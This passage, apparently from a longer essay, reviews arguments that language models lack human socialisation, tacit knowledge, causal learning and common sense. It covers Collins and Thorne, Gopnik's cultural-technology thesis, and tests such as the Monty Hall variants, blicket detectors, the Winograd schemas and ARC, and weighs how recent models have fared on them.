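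A child first learns spoken language and moral concepts at home, then written language at school, and later perhaps the language and skills of a profession. On this account, a language model misses the home stage and starts partway through the school stage. Collins speculates that small children get the idea of truth from parents who call the same thing by the same name every time. The internet is much less consistent. He argues that a newborn who could miraculously read, but whose only introduction to the world was the internet, would form no stable picture of the world, even with human consciousness.

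He used this to explain why ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One didn't exist as far as he could tell, two had altered versions of other people's titles, and one had errors in its title and date. Developers correct such behaviour by training models on human judgements, which he calls retrospective socialisation.

An anonymous referee objected that the paper was out of date before publication, since a newer version of ChatGPT had not made the same mistakes about Collins's books. Collins replied that a better result means little until someone explains the mechanism behind it. That is a reasonable demand when trying to explain how models work, but it is a weak defence of a prediction, because a forecast about what machines will do can fail before anyone understands why.

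### What scientists say before they write it down

The latest version of the argument, by Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne, is about new knowledge. They describe science as moving from fragile ideas, which small groups of experts discuss mostly out loud, to settled results that anyone can read. A model trained on text learns about new ideas late in this process.

Their example of knowledge that started out unwritten is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, as the group did. This made one wire short enough for the laser to fire. A builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered, and the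 explanation became widely known only later.

Deciding what to ignore takes similar knowledge. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional, with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained. The physicists chose not to follow it up because they had never heard of the author or the journal, both the paper and the journal seemed to cite a closed circle of people, and the paper struck them as typical of cranky, long-outdated attacks on relativity. One of them said he knew about the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

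Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within closed groups of experts, to which language models have no access. But the case only shows how physicists decide, and doesn't test how well a model would judge the same paper. Several of the physicists' reasons rest on things that can be found in print, such as an author's lack of a track record or a journal's pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria from written sources, but object that a statistical measure of what is normal would also exclude every radical innovation.

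They expect machines to contribute more to some sciences than to others. In what they call *hypernormal* science, researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, limited only by time and money. Their example is molecular biology, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute at its research front. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to sciences bound up with policy, such as the study of Covid lockdowns, where the answer depends partly on whether people will put up with the rules. Most research falls between these extremes, with experts still arguing about what to take seriously.

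### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tried to show that models only seem to get cleverer. They started from the Monty Hall problem, named after a game-show host. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, because door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, while the other closed door has a two-in-three chance.

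In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got it right. Collins and Thorne think the models had probably either absorbed online discussion of the puzzle or been corrected by hand.

In April 2025 they wrote a new version in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats. A contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant must decide whether to switch. All 20 models they tested gave the standard answer, which is to switch. Some responses mentioned the apocalypse, but only to add that the mathematics stayed the same. The people who answered noticed that a goat gives milk and meat, while a car is not much use without petrol. Anyone who wants a goat should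 stick with A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

This striking contrast rests on a small number of human answers. Collins and Thorne received 14 replies and discarded four, two because the respondents gave no explanation and two because they got caught up in disputing the original solution. The remaining ten respondents all raised the possibility that the goat was now the better prize, though some then got the odds wrong. The respondents had also just read an explanation of the ordinary puzzle, which may have alerted them that the new detail mattered. And "switch" isn't clearly a mistake, since nothing in the question indicates that the contestant wants a goat.

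Even if it was a mistake, lack of socialisation isn't the only explanation. Collins and Thorne describe a fault called *overshadowing*, in which a famous problem appears so often in the written record that a model misses a change in its wording. GPT-4o, for example, gave a 50% chance of survival to a cat that was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box. They accept that this could also describe the apocalypse answers. In that case, the models may have had the information about what goats are worth to hungry people but failed to use it.

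### Whether the revised claim can fail

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, because people would discuss it and the models would learn from the discussion. The prediction is honest, but it means that later success on this puzzle can't count against them. They could explain either result by whether the answer had entered the written record yet.

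Collins and Thorne's general claim, that language models fail as soon as they face a new kind of question that the written record doesn't discuss, is easier to test. A researcher could write a batch of new puzzles, publish half of them with solutions and keep the rest private. If later models improved only on the published half, the result would strongly support their claim, but equal improvement on the private half would be very hard for them to explain.

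Collins and Thorne already have one result of this kind, and it counts against their argument. After ChatGPT had begun to handle the glass-door version correctly, Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Few people had probably written about that scenario, and Collins and Thorne admit that how the model did it "remains a puzzle". To dismiss the result as too close to the glass-door version to count as new, they would need a definition of "new" fixed before they saw the answers, because the apocalypse puzzle is also a variation on Monty Hall.

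Reinforcement learning also counts against the idea that models improve only because people write more, since it can lead a model to methods that nobody has written down. Collins and Thorne allow for improvements from training and design, and in places they claim only that *some* apparent progress comes from changes in what people have written. That claim is very likely true, but it is far too weak to support their conclusion that the technology will not exceed human understanding.

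The claim about spoken discourse has a different weakness, because engineers may give models access to speech. Collins and Thorne think models will soon be able to learn from speech if they can't already, and they imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists, as Collins once placed himself. They say it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first, and they worry that nobody could control what models absorbed from unrestricted talk. They also count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of the conversation. A model that could read a laboratory's messages and the transcripts of its meetings would therefore have some of what they say it lacks.

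Researchers could then give the model and a group of specialists the same unpublished papers and compare which ones each selected as worth pursuing. The specialists would have to say beforehand whether their field was hypernormal. AI systems have already proved mathematical conjectures, and if a field could be called hypernormal whenever a machine succeeded in it, no result could count against Collins and Thorne.

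## Language models as a cultural technology and not as minds

Harry Collins thinks a machine would have to join human society to match human intelligence. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, also stresses how much people learn from one another, but she compares language models to writing, print and libraries. She calls these *cultural technologies*, meaning tools a society uses to store and pass on what its members know. If she is right, improving language models makes them better at storing and passing on knowledge but doesn't bring human-level AI closer.

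The view draws on research into *cumulative culture*, knowledge that grows over generations because people learn from others and add improvements.

### Toddlers and apes

The human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's. One hypothesis is that the larger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking. The rival *cultural intelligence hypothesis* is that people evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use them to learn most other thinking skills. Toddlers, who have not yet learned much this way, should outperform apes on every kind of task if the first hypothesis is right, but only on social tasks if the second is.

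Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries and a care centre. Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward after the experimenter moved it and using a stick to get one that was out of reach. In the social tasks, they had to use an experimenter's cues to find a reward, work out what someone had tried and failed to do, or solve a puzzle after watching a demonstration.

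On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. The chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick, but the children did better when they had to judge cause and effect before acting. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes 33% to 36%.

The cultural hypothesis predicts this pattern, but there are reasons for caution. The experimenter was always human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species, which probably widened the social gap. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while a toddler who matches them still has years of development ahead. And the physical tasks may be too coarse to pick up real differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did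 about as well as the apes on the same tests.

### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues looked at what happens to capable adults in a place whose culture they don't share. This has happened many times, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call it "the lost European explorer experiment" in *The cultural niche*.

Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships, a hand-picked crew and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's crew had about two years to learn how to live there, but all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd in *Culture*. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island and spent two winters there. He learned from the Netsilik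 how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

Seal hunting shows how much there was to learn. The hunter had to find a breathing hole in the ice, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and feel out its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the gap, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

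Watching is not always enough either. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) describes how Burke and Wills were stranded at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior and could neither fish nor hunt. They lived on fish from the local people and on nardoo, a fern that the locals made into food. Both men died, and a common explanation is that they skipped preparation steps that make nardoo safe to live on, not knowing that the steps mattered.

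These cases are messy experiments. The Inuit lived in small groups, and the island might not have fed 129 more people, however skilled. Franklin's men may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer case because they were used to their environment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed their older, more knowledgeable members, and the group lost its kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered these tools, but for about 40 years nobody could make them. Without bows they couldn't hunt caribou, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

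In a laboratory study, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple learning programs develop virtual artefacts on a computer. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected. But the participants' own reasoning was also important in producing innovations.

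This research is a problem for anyone who expects a machine to become capable through reasoning power alone, since Franklin's crew could reason but couldn't feed themselves. It is less relevant to a machine that has read what other people worked out. MacLean (2016) separates the question of what accumulated culture has done for human thinking from the question of how humans became so good at acquiring culture. A language model gets a large share of that culture from its training text, but Gopnik and her colleagues doubt that it has the abilities people bring to learning from it.

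### Card catalogues, markets and stone soup

Gopnik set out the position in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), argues that the debate about whether large models are intelligent agents is misconceived. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model has summarised, and with the workers who rated its answers. The model connects the user to those people, as a library connects a reader to authors.

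They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which they call *social technologies*. Nobody expects a market to become conscious, but its prices sum up a great deal about how people make and use products, and buyers can act on them without knowing any of the details. A government's categories similarly summarize a population. Both summaries lose information, as does a language model's summary of human writing.

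Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, gives the technical reason for the comparison. Suppose a phrase in the training text continues with "mat" 60% of the time and with "sofa" 40% of the time. Training scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average score is highest when the model gives "mat" exactly 60% and "sofa" 40%, so training pushes the model to reproduce the frequencies in the text, whether or not what people wrote was true. Farrell and colleagues therefore argue that models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity.

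People, by contrast, can perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their beliefs about it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that libraries and markets are useful only because people have these abilities, since somebody must discover things before anyone can pass them on. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have them, but in 2025 they judged all such systems very far from having them. Making language models larger, they wrote, would not change what kind of thing the models are. Shalizi thinks worrying that models will grow into AGI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues running wild.

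Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, makes the case with three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, gets out of control. Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that many stories about AI are like this, and that this is "not the correct story" for current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers offer to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to improve it with carrots and onions until it is delicious. The equivalent claim about AI, already in the *Science* article, is that the models owe their success less to a clever algorithm than to libraries, the web, and the many people who write for them, rate their answers and prompt them.

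That is a fair account of where a language model's knowledge came from, but it applies to people as well. Amundsen owed his success on King William Island mostly to what he learned from the Netsilik, yet people don't regard him as just a summary of their knowledge.

### What the thesis implies about dates

If the thesis is right, rising benchmark scores show how well a library answers questions, and extending the trend can't predict when an artificial agent will arrive. That date would depend on other research, for example in robotics, and progress in language models is weak evidence about that research. The thesis would therefore remove much of the evidence for early dates, though it doesn't provide a later one.

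However, it does so only for some definitions of AGI. A library that did most economically valuable work would meet OpenAI's definition. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to automate tasks that only people could do before, and they think that viewing the models as cultural technologies implies a larger potential impact, on the scale of print or markets. To argue that such a library would still fall short of human performance, they need to name something people can do that it can't, and they propose handling unusual situations. A statistical model is most accurate in situations common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

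Farrell and Shalizi develop this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Much of the essay is about whether AI could replace a government bureaucracy. An official who meets a strange case may rethink what the policy means, but an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with great confidence. Officials also have to trade off goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, for instance, America's public works agency had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Farrell and Shalizi argue that optimisation cannot settle such a choice.

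They are right about optimisation, but officials have no such method either. Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of holding machines to a standard that no person meets, and the same complaint applies here, since a machine would only have to weigh the goals about as well as officials do. The point about rare cases is more serious, but it too concerns a trade-off within a given model. A better model can improve on both common and rare cases, and the argument doesn't show that it must remain worse than people on the rare ones.

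Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, but they deny that today's leading models or their near-future descendants will be systematically better than collective human processes at making such trade-offs reliably. That is a prediction about performance, and it could be wrong. They have a practical reason for wanting to change the subject. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing many government experts might harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to go anyway.

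### Teapots and blickets

Gopnik's group had already tested whether models could deal with the unfamiliar. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguished *imitation*, which stays within what people already know, from *innovation*, which goes beyond it. They expected language models to be good at imitation and poor at innovation.

One experiment included the problem of drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with a compass but doesn't help; a teapot, whose round bottom can be traced; and a stove, which is useless here. To test innovation, the researchers asked which object would solve the problem. To test imitation, they asked which object went best with a compass (the expected answer was the ruler). They gave a series of such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five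 language models. Each model got every problem six times, once for each order of the choices, because the order could affect its answer.

| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

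Every model did worse on innovation than on imitation. Picking objects at random would solve a third of the innovation problems, so text-davinci-003's score of 8.9% suggests that the associated object misled it. One would expect this from a system that relies on which words appear together.

The results for GPT-4 are much less favourable to the thesis. It was clearly behind the adults, but its gap to the children was about nine percentage points, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance. OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than four months after text-davinci-003. *Imitation versus Innovation*, the researchers' preprint of May 2023, did not include GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable" than adults and children at this task. The version published five months later described them as "less capable than humans". Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell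 whether GPT-4 improved because of training on images or human feedback, but in either case a gap that narrows this fast doesn't look like a difference in kind.

The other experiment was about discovering causes. A *blicket detector* is a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. A child who works out which rule applies can use it to narrow down which blocks are blickets. The researchers made up the word and the machine so that nobody could rely on what they had read or heard. When children played with a virtual version, even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start the machine.

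The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. A typical description gave the colours of the blocks a child had put on the machine and whether it lit up. The models had the same evidence as the children but did not arrive at the right principle. Yiu and colleagues give no percentages for this result. Some models also cited the group's earlier articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers, a problem that affects any such test once its results are public.

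They tested two reinforcement learning algorithms after training them on every possible principle, and these also did far worse than the children. Yiu and colleagues still ended their title with "(Yet)" and wrote that systems that learn by acting might come closer to the way children seek the truth.

These models are now more than three years old. Today's agents face a harder version of the blicket problem in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where they have to work out the rules by playing. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on these games when it could keep its reasoning. The games are closed and rule-bound, but the blicket detector is too. If children differed from models because they could figure out a new device by experiment, that difference is gone, at least on a screen.

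### Libraries that act

The thesis depends on treating "cultural technology" and "agent" as alternatives, and one reply is that a single thing can be both. A teacher, for example, passes on culture and also acts. A language model in a loop with tools passes on what programmers have written about fixing software, and then it fixes the software. Shalizi anticipated something like this, arguing that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. But unlike a card catalogue, a model can produce a command that a computer runs, and that command deletes a file or fixes a program just as if a person had typed it.

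The remaining distinction is about goals. Farrell and colleagues count designing new goals among the marks of an intelligent agent, and today's agents mostly get theirs from users and developers. This may well matter for whether a machine has a mind, but it matters less for whether it can do a job, since most employees also work toward goals set by their employer.

Another reply denies the premise that training teaches a model only to reproduce text. That premise described next-word prediction well, but reinforcement learning can reward a model for other results, such as writing a program that passes its tests. If only one continuation in a thousand leads to such a program, training can make that continuation the usual one. Shalizi grants in a footnote that developers can deliberately move a model away from the distribution of its training text, and that human feedback does this to some extent.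 The *Science* article discusses reinforcement learning only as another way for human judgement to get into the model. That description fits ratings by human workers but not scores that come from running a program.

The language models and the two reinforcement learning algorithms that failed the blicket test each lacked a source of learning that children have. In 2023 the language models had absorbed a great deal of culture but had learned little from the consequences of actions, while the algorithms had learned from consequences but had no culture to draw on. Developers have since combined both kinds of learning in one system, much as a child does. The main limit, which Dreyfus saw, is that someone has to define success. That is easy in mathematics and software, but a defender of Gopnik's view can say that the real test is the physical and social world, where success is hard to define and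 feedback is slow.

Research on cumulative culture suggests a third reply. If people owe their abilities mainly to what earlier generations worked out, a machine that absorbs everything those generations wrote down could gain such abilities without being cleverer than people. On this view, new knowledge doesn't depend on some special ability of individual minds. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, an article on how societies innovate, large leaps typically come from luck and from recombining existing ideas, and rarely from someone reasoning about causes. A machine that has most of the existing ideas in one place should be good at recombining them, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that people had not.

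This seems the most damaging of the replies, because it uses the sceptics' own evidence. But that evidence also shows where the short cut may fail. The Polar Inuit remembered the kayak and still couldn't build one. Written instructions preserve far more than a fading memory does, but they leave out whatever the writer did without noticing, which is Collins's point about tacit knowledge. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups did best when they were only partly connected, probably because their members then kept trying different things. This suggests a further difficulty, since a thousand copies of one model are trained on the same books and tend to make the same mistakes. Farrell and colleagues also worry about this sameness, and suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another. If that worked, the models together would start to resemble the society that wrote the books.

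## What psychologists say the machines lack, and how their tests have fared

Gopnik's blicket experiments compared how children and machines find things out. Other psychologists have tried to list the mental equipment children bring to such tasks and to show that machines lack it. Some of these critics, and some AI researchers who shared their doubts, proposed tests they thought machines would fail without it. Machines have since passed most of these tests, and people disagree about what that means.

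*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known list of abilities that machines lack. It starts with two that appear in infancy. *Intuitive physics* is the expectation that objects are solid, hold together and continue to exist. *Intuitive psychology* is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game assumes the figure on the screen is trying to get some things and avoid others, and so knows which objects are good before playing. The rest of the list concerns learning. People build models of what causes what, assemble new ideas from parts they already have, and get better at learning as they go.

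Their main example was *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind had trained a neural network on it for the equivalent of 924 hours of play, while a professional gamer got about two hours of practice. The network scored less than 10% as much as the gamer. Later versions reached 96%, but also needed a great deal of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within about 20 minutes. They could also have switched at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the network would have needed retraining.

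A reviewer objected that the network had started from nothing, whereas the people had years of experience with other problems. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of putting their point, since people never start from scratch. But a large language model doesn't start from scratch either. It has already been trained on text about thousands of other games before it plays a new one, and someone can give it a new goal by describing it. At least one item on the list, learning how to learn, seems to have come from training on a huge range of material, without anyone designing it in.

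That outcome doesn't refute the paper. Lake and colleagues expected future networks to have more of these abilities, either built in or learned. They also wrote that their argument had little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate human thinking. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that human-level AI is far off must also assume that no machine could match people without these abilities.

### The data gap

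Children learn to talk from far less language than models are trained on. In 1995 the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley estimated from recordings of American families that by age four a child in the poorest homes has heard about 13 million words, and a child in a professional home about 45 million. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) mentions language models trained on half a trillion words, which is 11,000 times the higher figure and 38,000 times the lower one.

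The gap has since grown. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 11 trillion words. A child in one of the talkative families would need about a million years to hear that many.

This shows that the two learn differently, but it overstates how inefficient the models are, because they also learn much that a four-year-old doesn't know, such as contract law and many languages. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to reach a child's level. Entrants in BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, train models on at most 100 million words, and the best do well on tests of grammar.

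Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data as the biggest language models, nearly all of it through the eyes. He concluded that text alone won't produce human-level AI. But if his estimate is right, children don't learn from very little data after all.

The most important factor for forecasts is how much experience a machine needs with an unfamiliar task *after* its general training. The ARC puzzles, discussed below, measure this directly.

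### Abstraction and meaning

Gary Marcus, a former student of the psychologist Steven Pinker, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are poor at abstraction. In one demonstration, he trained a small network to repeat binary numbers but gave it only even ones, which end in 0. People who see a few examples conclude that the answer is always the same as the question. When Marcus gave the network an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end, because it had learned about each digit separately and had not learned the general rule of repeating the input.

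Infants seem to have such a notion. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up syllables in a pattern like "ga ti ga". The infants then paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern, like "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the old one. Since all the syllables were new, the infants must have picked up the pattern itself. Marcus concluded that minds have machinery for rules with variables, and that a network without it would be unreliable, doing well on familiar cases but failing on slightly different ones. He wanted to combine networks with the symbols of early AI.

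Current systems do something like this when they write and run programs. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a newspaper's trial of the South Korean university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved most problems without running code but used Python to check two by listing every possibility. Marcus can fairly count that in his favour. But nobody had to attach the kind of separate reasoning module he had in mind, because the network learned to write the symbols itself.

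The linguist Emily Bender makes a different argument, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller made the case by imagining two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. In a paper the following year, Bender and other colleagues called systems trained this way "stochastic parrots".

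The claim that the octopus doesn't understand resembles Searle's Chinese room argument and, on its own, sets no limit on performance. With the bear example, Bender and Koller also made a prediction about performance, which they supported by showing that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave useless replies to the same plea. Current models give sensible replies, partly because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages, and partly because developers now also train models on images and on what happens when a program runs. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn some meaning from such data, so their argument applies better to the systems of 2020 than to today's.

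### Four fallacies and Moravec's paradox

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell was concerned more with why forecasters keep expecting success too soon than with any single missing ability. She named four fallacies.

One mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. People described Deep Blue, the chess computer, as such a step. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert Dreyfus's brother, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

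Another mistake is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains. Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

Mitchell took the name of the third fallacy, *wishful mnemonics*, from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976, McDermott complained that researchers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it did. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of benchmarks. When a program beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

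The last is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with the brain's processing power would need only the right software. Mitchell's examples include a report estimating that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough. Kurzweil's forecast rests on the same kind of reasoning.

These are good warnings, but they don't show that any given forecast is wrong. The monkey comparison fits Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It fits a general model less well, because the same system can take an exam, write software and steer a robot. Mitchell also listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, the year before ChatGPT came out.

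The fallacy about easy and hard things is a form of *Moravec's paradox*, which has held up much better. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily be made to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer. We don't notice how hard seeing is because we are all so good at it.

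Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates the paradox. It answered all 74 reading and mathematics questions it was given from the South Korean exam, in under five minutes by its own estimate. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 48 out of 100 and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total.

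Part of the trouble is with the controls rather than the model. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10. The models tested were also general language models, whereas the robots that tidied unfamiliar homes in 2025 were trained specifically for that task.

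Evolution may not be the reason machines learned language before physical skills. The internet holds trillions of words but very few records of what fingers feel when they grip a wet plate, so one would expect machines to learn language first even if both skills had evolved at the same time. The explanation matters for forecasts because companies can collect more data, while a billion years of evolution sounds like something engineers can't speed up.

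### The Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained this sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so it seemed that a machine would have to know something about councils and demonstrations.

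Levesque tried to rule out cheating. The two versions of each question had to differ by only a word or two, and the test used one of them at random, so a habit such as always picking the nearest noun would be right only half the time. He excluded pairs that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". People should get nearly every question right, and a machine that guesses should get 50%.

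At a 2016 competition on Winograd schemas, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1% as the first result above chance, in 2018. By May 2019 a system had reached 72.5%, and by November another had reached 90.1%, the score people still quote. After that, the test was no longer useful for comparing systems. Current models handle Winograd schemas without trouble.

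Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus and two of the people who developed the challenge with Levesque, concluded that the test had failed. They still saw little evidence that machines could reason consistently with common sense. They wrote that they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine must do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

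A larger set of such problems, called WinoGrande, gives some evidence about whether the success was a trick. It began with about 44,000 problems, and a program filtered out those that could be solved through word associations. The kind of model that had scored 90.1% on the original schemas got 79.1% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people, so the original test had probably overstated the machines' ability. But OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, which closed more than half of the remaining gap. If the models had relied only on word associations, the filtering should have done more lasting damage to their scores.

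Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder replacement tests, such as having a machine read a long document and answer open questions about it, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Millions of people now use AI for both. The researchers could still object that the machines do these things unreliably, but that is a much smaller claim than their original one.

### Marcus's stories and sums

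Marcus preferred short prompts that anyone could try. In early 2020 he prompted GPT-2 for the total number of trophies on a table after he had put two there and then added another. It answered five. Later that year he and Ernest Davis, who also wrote most of the Winograd schemas, tested its successor, GPT-3, with a story about a thirsty person who has a cold and accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died.

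Marcus and Davis took such answers to show that the model had learned how words go together and nothing about juice. They chose these examples to expose failures, so there was never a running score like a benchmark's. The exam results give a fair idea of how models now do on such questions, because a model that gets all 28 reading passages and 46 mathematics questions right will not miscount three trophies.

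Marcus has replied to such progress that developers fix particular errors while the general unreliability remains, and he has bet money on some of his predictions. He has a point, since models still miscount objects in pictures. But treating any error at all as evidence of a missing mechanism would repeat what Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy".

### ARC in three versions

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough practice. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The puzzles therefore assume only basic knowledge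 of objects, numbers and shapes, much like the early abilities on Lake's list.

Early results supported Chollet. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models took four years to go from 0% to 5%, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

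| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
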